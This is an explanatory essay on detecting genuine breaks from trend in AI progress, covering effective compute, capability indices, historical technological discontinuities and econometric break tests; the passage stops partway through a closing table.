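# How to tell a genuine break from trend in AI hardware and software progress

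## What counts as a break from trend?

Progress in artificial intelligence is uneven from month to month but fairly regular from year to year. Most measures, plotted against time on a suitable scale, scatter around a straight line. That line is the trend, the steady rate at which the measure has improved. Some scatter, usually called lumpiness, is normal because inventions, chips and new models arrive one at a time. A break from trend is a jump, or a change of pace, too large for the measure's usual variation to explain.

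### Where better models come from

A developer has three ways to train a better model. It can spend more to buy more chips. It can buy better chips, which do more computation per dollar or per watt, and this is hardware progress. Or it can get better results from the same computation through better algorithms, data or training methods, which is software progress. People often confuse spending with hardware progress because both increase a data centre's computing power, but a company that doubles its computing power by doubling its budget has made no hardware progress.

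The three sources multiply. Dollars times computation per dollar gives training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training compute times the efficiency gained from software gives effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × software efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that software progress cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability about sixfold each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer also doubles its spending every year and that computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 17-fold a year, or 4.1 doublings. If hardware progress doubles its pace, the total rises to only 4.6 doublings a year. If software progress doubles its pace instead, the total rises to 6.7. With numbers like these,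 a break in software would noticeably affect the quality of models, while the effect of a real break in hardware could be almost too small to notice.

Software progress includes much besides better algorithms, such as better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the published training recipes and the public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the period and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain, though at a scale far below that of any commercial model.

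Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to illustrate the natural way for a developer to measure software gains. A company trains its 2026 model on 3 × 10^25 operations. From the performance of its 2025 methods at various scales, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to do as well. The year's software gain is therefore a little over threefold. The same method can measure a single innovation's compute multiplier, which is the factor by which computation would have had to increase to give the same improvement.

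Multiplying the factors is a simplification, because some innovations help more at larger scale. In Davidson's example, again with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A developer that bought more chips would then record more software progress even if nobody had invented anything new.

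### Logarithmic scales

When a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its curve on an ordinary chart looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. It seems to have just taken off, whatever year the chart ends in. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios span equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 50 to 100. Growth at a constant rate becomes a straight line, and faster growth becomes a steeper one. Logarithms also turn products into sums, which is why one can add up the yearly doublings from spending, hardware and software.

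It is hard to judge by eye whether a line on such a chart is straight, though. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plotted the revenue of frontier AI companies on a log scale and got a line that "looks pretty linear". But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The slope on the log scale rose by almost 80% over that period.

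### Four measures

The price-performance of chips is the computing speed a dollar buys, for instance in operations per second per dollar of purchase price. It measures only hardware progress. Analysts plot it on a log scale, and it moves in steps because manufacturers sell chips in generations.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Pretraining loss measures how far off those predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for a text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51,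 so lower is better. Because the loss is already a logarithm (it is also called log-perplexity), charts of it use a linear vertical axis.

Loss has two limits, which also affect any measure built on it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare between model families, because developers cut text into tokens differently and test on different texts.

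The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses the limited range of any one benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions. Weak models all score near zero on a benchmark and strong ones all score near 100%, so it is informative only for a while. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks by giving each of about 200 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, much as chess players and chess puzzles have Elo ratings. The public index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

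The time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a person with suitable expertise. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher gives three examples: guessing from file names which file holds a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes about eight hours. When he spoke, in September 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months for five or six years, which is a factor of 3.3 a year.

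### Three shapes of departure

Suppose a measure has followed the line *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years and *b* is the yearly gain.

A level jump adds a one-off gain *J*, after which progress continues at the old rate: *y* = *a* + *bt* + *J*. The new line runs parallel to the old one, so every later release should land about *J* above the old line, even three years on.

In a slope change, the rate rises from *b* to *b* + *d* at some date, with no jump in level. The distance from the old line is zero on that date and then grows by *d* every year, so later releases are further above it.

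A trend that curves upward continuously has no break date, because its rate is always rising. In *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², for example, the gap above a straight line widens by more each year. Forecasts from such a curve depend heavily on how sharply it bends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted five upward curves to capability data, alongside a straight line and two models that permit a break. The curves ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

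Real data can mix the shapes. One of Epoch AI's break models fits one line to older models and another to reasoning models, so it allows a jump and a new slope at once. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, observes that a series of straight segments, each steeper than the last, amounts to upward curvature.

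### One release, 6 points above the line

Take an index that rises 15 points a year, and a new model that lands 6 points above the line.

If this is a level jump, the gain came with this model, and models released a year later will still be 6 points above the old line. If instead the slope has doubled, to 30 points a year, the excess grows by 15 points a year from the date of the change and reaches 6 points after about five months. In that case the new model is an ordinary point on a steeper line that began about five months before its release, though nobody had reason to notice the change then.

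The table shows how far each case is above the old trend line. It also includes a curve whose yearly rate rises from 15 points to 30 after one year and 45 after two.

| Months since the change | Level jump | Doubled slope | Upward curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 36 | 6 | 45 | 67.5 |

One release cannot distinguish a jump from a doubled slope, since both pass through the same point. The next release may not settle it either. For a model that arrives three months later, the level jump predicts an excess of 6 points and the doubled slope predicts nearly 10. That four-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty in real scores. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6. Six months after the first surprising model, the two predictions are 6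 and 13.5, and only then does the difference begin to exceed the error. How many releases this takes in practice is a question for statistical tests. The curve and the doubled slope are even harder to separate, since they have the same excess after two years in the table.

The 6 points may also be measurement error, or the developer may have spent unusually heavily on one training run and so reached a level that the trend would have reached later anyway. In both cases later models return to the old trend, and there was no lasting jump to explain.

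The shape of a break matters because people use the trend to judge how long they have to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability lies 60 points above the present value of the old line. At 15 points a year, it is four years off. After a level jump of 6 points, it is 3.6 years off, a one-time loss of about five months. If progress is instead 6 points above the old line because the slope has doubled, the capability is 1.8 years off, and progress toward every later milestone is also twice as fast. METR has based safety judgements on this kind of extrapolation. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held, but added that it could not rule out "significant trend-breaks".

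Forecasters have applied both readings to actual events. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the time horizon had recently grown faster because developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning until it rivalled pretraining. If the burst ended there, the commenter thought, it would have moved the long-run trend forward only once, by less than a year. At the other extreme, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers acceleration that compounds because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Naively extrapolating that curve gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

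### The axis, the models and the baseline

Two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether progress has sped up, without either having made an arithmetical mistake.

The choice of vertical axis can create an apparent break. Suppose a model's underlying capability rises by one equal step each year, and its benchmark score follows the usual S-curve. Its yearly scores might then run 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains grow from 7 points to 23 and then shrink again, so a chart of raw scores shows an acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though capability rose steadily. Similarly, a time horizon that doubles every seven months seems to accelerate sharply when plotted in hours, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm before looking for a break. An exponential curve on the logarithmic chart means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

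Even the ECI has no natural unit. Its points come from a statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 140 to 150. A straight line on the ECI is evidence of steady progress on that scale, but not necessarily of steady progress in general.

The choice of models on the chart also matters. If developers begin to publish small updates every few weeks, a plot of all releases may seem to show faster progress when only the rate of publishing has increased. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways: including only record-setting models; including only main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; carrying the standing record forward day by day; and drawing a smooth path between one record and the next. Its broad conclusions held in all four. When dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, however, the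 result changed with the selection. METR had put the recent slope at about twice the earlier one. Allowing for a jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's line of larger models, reduced the ratio to 1.63, and the fit was still good.

A claim that progress is some number of times faster also depends on the baseline, the earlier period that the analyst chooses for comparison. The clearest case comes from the pretraining losses of 13 models, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

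The denominator in that ratio is very small. Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before the change, so much of the steep stretch could be delayed progress arriving at once rather than a new trend. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year in the earlier period, the same later figures would count as a threefold speed-up.

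A fast baseline has the opposite effect. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (On an index that used to gain 15 points a year, that range means 4.5 to 30 extra points after one year.) But Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled, so almost all of METR's comparison period falls after frontier progress had already sped up.

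*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist opened in 2024, attributes the two doublings to different companies. The frontier is the best score that any developer has reached so far, and its break in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's own models show no speed-up that year. They sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, and because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster to begin with, it then caught up and became the frontier. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, so it would be wrong to multiply the two doublings and conclude that AI now improves four times as fast as it did in 2023.

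Totals can mislead in a similar way even when no company changes pace. In Todd's revenue figures, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Their combined growth rate rose only because Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. The industry really was growing faster, but no event had made either company speed up.

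## How uneven is ordinary technological progress?

To interpret a surprising point on a chart of AI progress, one needs to know how large surprises usually are. Other technologies have much longer records than AI, and researchers have searched them for jumps. The broadest search is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. The group kept adding cases until *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarized the results for 37 trends (38 by her closing count), including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the ratings of chess programs.

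### Jumps measured in years

Metres of building height and degrees of temperature have no common unit, so the group converted every jump into time. It worked out how many years the old trend would have needed to make the same gain, then subtracted the years that had actually passed:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a measure that stands still for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in one step scores zero.

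The group recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. To count as robust, a jump also had to depart clearly from a well-established trend. A researcher judged this without a formal test, and the result could depend on the assumed shape of the trend. For example, the steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the growth of warships had been closer to a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

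Grace counted ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a century and five that produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events beat the group's best guess of the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to make this remarkable. About a third of the trends contained a large robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

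AI Impacts calls these figures a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because it started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It found some of them by searching for images of abrupt graphs. Even in this sample, many trends were smooth, including the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look large in slow fields and small in fast ones. If the measure in the example had been gaining 20 units a year instead of two, the same leap to 800 would have equaled five years of progress, and the group would not have recorded it. The group found no ten-year jumps in chess ratings or image-recognition error rates, but both fields move so quickly that a ten-year jump would have to be enormous. For AI, it is more useful to compare a jump with the trend's usual variation.

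### Pyramids, superconductors and aeroplanes

The height of the tallest human-built structure rose from 5 metres to 13 over about seven thousand years. Then, around 2650 BC, Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. Four more pyramids each broke the record, reaching 146.5 metres within about a century. Grace concludes that the more basic event was a change in the growth rate, which began with Djoser.

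The new rate did not last. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. If the trend from Djoser to the last of the five had continued, the tallest tower would have reached nearly a kilometre within another thousand years. Five records in a row showed that building had sped up, but nobody could have used them to predict when the burst would end.

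The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, changed slope in a more lasting way. It had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists believed that theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. The discovery was surprising as physics and began a period of faster progress, but it was only 26 years ahead of a trend so uneven that Grace did not count the jump as robust. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, 140 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts puts the rate from then on at 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old one.

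Aeroplanes had been improving for years before they appeared in the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 they could fly only a few hundred feet, but a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. All the gains in speed since 1903 entered the record on one day, because until then no plane had qualified. Any benchmark that gives no credit for a half-finished task can produce the same jump, even if the models being tested are improving steadily.

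By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking, and it comes from the same hand-picked trends. If it holds up, a large jump is some reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Records come in bursts

Larger data sets show that progress is uneven over much shorter periods. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, across 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They defined the frontier as the best value yet reached by the top 1% of a year's products, and counted any rise in the frontier of more than about 26% as an advance. Episodes of advance lasted a single year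 in 77.8% of cases. The first year supplied 79.3% of the gain, on average, in three-year periods that began with an advance, compared with 33% if progress were perfectly even.

The second figure overstates the contrast because each period starts in a year chosen for its large gain, and in any noisy series such years tend to be better than the ones that follow. Still, it is evidently common in electronics for a component's performance to leap one year and then barely move for two.

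*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined the timing of records in 6.8 million solutions to problems in nine fields, including 385 tasks in AI. Most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record, and most records arrived in short clusters. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. If records were independent of one another, their number would vary between tasks by roughly the square root of the average at most. In the data, the variation grew about as fast as the average, so some tasks had many records and others few, for no reason that an early observer could have seen.

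Three record-setting models in one quarter are therefore weak evidence of a new trend. The comparison is limited because Yin and Wang measured time in attempts instead of months and counted every improvement as a record, regardless of size. A field that doubles its attempts per month will set more records per month even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

### A random walk with drift

None of this gives a number for how far a technology normally strays from its forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one and tested it on the yearly costs of 53 improving technologies, from polyester fibre to solar panels. They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift:

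*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average yearly change (negative when the cost is falling), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*, the technology's volatility.

In a random walk, next year's forecast starts from this year's value, so every shock moves the level permanently. Small jumps in level therefore happen in every ordinary year, and only an unusually large one needs a special explanation. When a series instead scatters around a straight line, a lucky year doesn't help predict the next one, and the series soon returns to the line.

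Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes on record, takes their average as the drift and extends it *τ* years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate along the way, with a total variance of *τK*². The estimated drift is also slightly off, and that mistake repeats every year, which adds a variance of *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Together they give

standard error = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

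Solar panels have a volatility of 0.15. With ten years of data, a forecast two years ahead has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2 + 4/10), or about 0.23. If the cost turns out to be half the forecast, so that a dollar buys twice as much as expected, the forecast has missed by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is about three standard errors.

The table gives the standard error for the same volatility at other horizons and with shorter or longer records.

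| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 10 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead, but it matters a good deal for one ten years ahead. With ten years of data, a result ten years later that is twice the level the trend predicts is only about one standard error away, which is not unusual.

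A deviation of three standard errors is also more likely than a normal curve implies, because the forecaster has to estimate the volatility from the same ten changes. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. Under this distribution, the chance of a doubling beyond trend within two years is about 1 in 130, compared with 1 in 700 under a normal curve.

The shocks are not independent either. In thousands of forecasts made as if from past dates, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model fitted these errors well once 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change. Good years then tend to follow good years, which for a while looks just like a steeper trend. In the solar example, this raises the standard error from 0.23 to about 0.28, so a doubling beyond trend is 2.5 standard errors and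 has a chance of roughly 1 in 60. Someone who follows 60 such technologies should expect about one of them to do this in any two-year period, even if none has broken from its trend.

Volatility differs greatly between technologies. Farmer and Lafond estimate it at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard computer memory. Even if shocks are independent, the same doubling amounts to 1.9 standard errors for transistors but only 1.2 for DRAM. The implications for AI chips depend on the history of semiconductors, but a threshold based on solar panels would clearly raise false alarms.

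In general, faster-improving technologies were noisier. The fastest in the set, DNA sequencing, had a drift of −0.84 a year and a volatility of 0.83. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate for AI software is 1.8 in natural logarithms, more than twice the pace of DNA sequencing, so the historical pattern suggests only that AI software's volatility may be high. Forecasters have to estimate the actual value from AI's own short record, which makes every forecast less certain.

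### Many small lumps or a few large ones

In the random walk model, every shock is drawn from the same bell curve, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign in their forecast errors that extreme shocks were more common than this curve predicts. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, have long disagreed about whether extreme shocks will be as rare in AI.

The disagreement over whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones goes back at least to an email exchange in *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Hanson argued that if progress came from "a half dozen big win insights", they would all fit on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly untrue, he concluded that most of the progress had to come from many small insights that take years to accumulate.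 Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity can be stated in two sentences and still take years to understand. He granted that small insights matter but held that a few large ones do too.

Hanson later developed his side on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A single innovation can transform one firm's product, but a nation's economy combines the work of many firms and grows far more steadily. He expects broadly capable AI to behave more like the nation. The arithmetic supports him where the lumps are independent, because the average of 16 unrelated series, each with a volatility of 0.15, has a volatility of less than 0.04. Combining benchmarks in the ECI reduces volatility less than this, because a better model usually raises many of the scores at once.

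*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives three reasons to expect sudden gains even from steady effort. One advance can make the next possible, as farming led to trade records and so to writing. A process can feed on its own output. In the first nuclear reactor, the reaction died away until each fission caused slightly more than one other, and then it doubled every two minutes. And one piece of knowledge, which Yudkowsky calls an insight, can make a whole range of problems easier to solve at once, as calculus did. If AI research yields such insights, gains on different tasks are not independent, so adding them up does not smooth out the jumps.

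Yudkowsky and Hanson later argued over AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his view. The program had a simpler design than its predecessors and used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. Computer Go programs had also gone from no serious wins against professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that one large gain should barely change anyone's estimate of how gains are distributed, just as one great earthquake barely changes estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

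Hanson also proposed a test. Larger advances attract more citations, and citation counts, divided by their field's average, follow almost the same curve in most fields. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and he expected that they were not. He acknowledged that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same curve however large its biggest advances were.

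In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues that the level of technology rises smoothly, but its growth rate has changed in a few enormous steps. By his estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years once farming began, and every 15 years since industry began. He thinks another such step is likely within about 150 years.

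A leap on a single AI benchmark fits both views, but they differ on what else to expect. If Hanson is right, a broad index will climb steadily even as single benchmarks leap, no developer will stay far ahead for long, and a real break will be a change of slope. If Yudkowsky is right, a broad index should sometimes leap too, further gains should follow quickly, and whoever has the decisive insight may pull away from everyone else.

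The timing of records also cannot settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yin and Wang reproduced their bursts of records with a simple model in which some attempts start afresh with a radically new design and the rest refine the current best one component at a time. The pattern is roughly the same whatever the share of radical attempts, even if there are none. Bursts would therefore appear under either view, so one has to look at the size of the gains.

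*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much each major innovation in language-model training improved efficiency at the scale of 2023. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. A factor of 352, or 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The figure is extrapolated from small experiments, but if it is even roughly right, the gains were far more concentrated than Hanson suggests.

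The Transformer's lead, however, widens as training runs grow. In models trained on 10^15 operations, all the innovations in the study together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. The 352-fold gain appears at around 10^22 operations. If the lead grows as a power of training compute, and compute grows by a constant factor each year, the lead does too. On these figures, Yudkowsky is right about where most of the gain came from, but the chart would look much as Hanson expects, with a steeper line and no jump in the year of the invention.

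## How long does it take to tell a break from noise?

Suppose the index from the earlier example, which rises 15 points a year, has scores that scatter by about 3 points and a new model arrives every three months. If the rate of progress doubles, we need nine months to a year of new data to be reasonably sure that it has changed. A speed-up half that size takes about a year and a half to detect. When US productivity growth roughly doubled in the 1990s, official forecasts took about four years to catch up. The methods for detecting such changes come mostly from econometrics, the statistics of economic data.

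### A date chosen in advance

The simplest method is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. An analyst picks a date, fits one line to all the data, and adds up the squared distances of the points from it. The analyst then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared distances again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

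F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the squared error with one line, and S₂ is the squared error with two. There are n data points, and each line has k coefficients, here two (a level and a slope). If 20 releases give S₁ = 240 and S₂ = 144, then F is 5.3. If nothing had changed, a value that large would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time.

That percentage holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. The econometrician Bruce Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists associate it with a slowdown in many countries because they have already seen the slowdown, so a conventional test for a break in 1974 proves little. An analyst makes the same mistake by noticing a bend in a chart of AI capabilities, looking up which model came out at that time, and then testing for a break at its release date.

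Testing a properly chosen date can still mislead, because a significant result may reflect a change at some other date (Boldea and Hall 2025, *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*). If progress sped up in April, a test for a break in September will probably detect it too, and analysts will wrongly attribute the speedup to whatever happened in September.

### Searching for the date

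In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested calculating the test statistic for every possible break date and taking the largest. Nobody knew how large that maximum would tend to be by chance alone until about 1990, when Donald Andrews and others worked it out, so the method is now called the Quandt-Andrews test.

The largest estimated change across many dates needs a higher threshold than the estimate at one date, because each extra date is another chance for noise to produce a large estimate. When nothing has changed, the estimate at a single date fixed in advance exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time. If the analyst instead searches the middle 70% of a long series for a shift in its average, the largest estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 40% of the time. Bringing false alarms back to 5% requires a threshold of about 3. Searching for a bend in a trend line raises the false alarm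 rate less, because lines that bend at neighbouring dates look much alike. In that case, a threshold of 1.96 gives nearly 20% false alarms, and a threshold of about 2.5 brings them back to 5%.

These figures come from the theory of long series, and AI data sets are short. Boldea and Hall recommend always finding the threshold by simulation, known as a bootstrap. For a chart of AI models, one version goes as follows:

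1. Fit a single line to all the releases and record each one's distance from it.
2. Flip the sign of each distance at random and add the results back to the line. This creates an artificial history with realistic scatter and no break.
3. Search the artificial history for its best break date and record the test statistic.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and count how often an artificial history gives a statistic as large as the real one.

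The correction can reverse a conclusion. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched for a break in a model of US economic growth using about 200 quarters of data from 1960 to 2011. The chance of a false alarm was 0.8% according to the standard tables but 10.6% according to simulation, which most economists would not accept as evidence of a break. Most charts of AI progress have far fewer data points.

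The best-fitting date is also less certain than it looks. Hansen found overwhelming evidence that US growth became steadier in the early 1980s. One common method dated the change to within two quarters of 1983, while another allowed any date from late 1980 to late 1993. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reports that the more cautious method sometimes gives an interval as long as the whole data set, even for a very large break. An analyst can therefore be confident that progress sped up without knowing which inventions or products came before the speed-up.

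The search also works poorly for recent changes, which matter most to forecasters. Analysts usually exclude breaks in the first and last 15% of the data, because a line through a few points at either end is unreliable. On a three-year record, this means the search can't detect a break in the last five months. Andrews later devised a test for recent breaks, which compares the trend line's errors on the latest few releases with its errors on every earlier run of the same length. With 20 earlier releases there are only 18 earlier runs of three, so the strongest possible finding is that the latest three fit worse than all 18.

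### Several breaks, and data that are still arriving

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to series with several breaks. The analyst first tests for no breaks against some number up to a maximum, usually five. If that test detects a break, the analyst compares one break with two, then two with three, until an extra break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each round adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each of five rounds to keep the total near 5%. The usual rule that each segment must contain at least 15% of the data allows segments of only three points in a series of 20 releases, and almost any three points lie fairly close to some line. A common shortcut is to find the largest break, hold its date fixed, and then look for the next. Casini and Perron note that this can fail for breaks in a trend line, where estimating all the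 dates together is safer.

An analyst who follows progress as it happens can keep a running sum of forecast errors, known as CUSUM. After each release, the analyst adds the difference between the result and the forecast to the total. While the old trend holds, errors above and below the forecast roughly cancel, but after a break they fall mostly on one side and the total grows in that direction.

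Suppose models arrive every two months and the slope doubles from 15 points a year to 30. The next three releases land 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old line on average, a total of 15. If the noise is 3 points per release, the total has a standard error of 5.2, so the excess reaches 2.9 standard errors after six months. But a one-time jump of 5 points, with no change in slope, would produce the same total. A running sum can quickly show that models are ahead of the old trend, but not whether they will keep pulling away from it. Hansen's 1992 paper similarly criticizes the test for mainly detecting changes in a series' average level. Checking the sum after every release also raises the chance of a false alarm, so the alarm threshold has to allow for the whole period of watching.

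### Comparing whole curves

Analysts can also compare complete descriptions of the data, such as a straight line and a line with one bend. The bent line has two extra parameters, the change in slope and its date, so it will always fit at least as well. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for them:

BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

S is the squared error, p is the number of parameters, and the line with the lower BIC wins. With 20 releases, the bent line wins only if it reduces the squared error by at least 26%. That takes a change in slope of about 2.4 standard errors, close to the 2.5 that a proper search requires. With ten releases, the threshold drops to about 1.9 standard errors, even though small samples call for more caution. A BIC win for the bent line is therefore weak evidence when the chart has few points.

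A harder test is to check how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. In its study of four capability measures, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to the early data, starting with at least four or five points, and measured their errors in predicting later models. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and measured again. The main score was the average error over the following six months. A curve that bends to follow noise predicts new data badly even though it fits the old data well, so the test penalizes unnecessary complexity without needing a penalty formula.

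The method is weaker on short records because the forecast periods overlap, so one surprising release affects the score at many steps and may decide which curve ranks first. Epoch AI checked whether dropping any single release would change the ranking, and kept every curve that came first in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test. Several curves can pass this check, in which case the data support an acceleration but don't show how long it will last.

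### The wait in months

How long a change of slope takes to detect depends on how precisely the analyst can measure the new slope. Suppose *n* releases are evenly spaced over *T* years and each scatters around the new line by *σ* points. The standard error of the slope is

σ × √[12(n − 1) ÷ (n(n + 1))] ÷ T

With *σ* = 3, three releases in six months give a standard error of 8.5 points a year. A rise in slope of 15 points a year is 1.8 standard errors, which isn't convincing even if the analyst knew the date of the break in advance. Six releases in a year reduce the standard error to 3.6 points a year, so the same rise is 4.2 standard errors.

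The table shows the size of the change, measured in standard errors, for releases three months apart. A threshold of 3 standard errors is reasonable when nobody knew the date of the break beforehand.

| Months from first to last new release | Releases | Slope up 15 a year | Up 7.5 | Up 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
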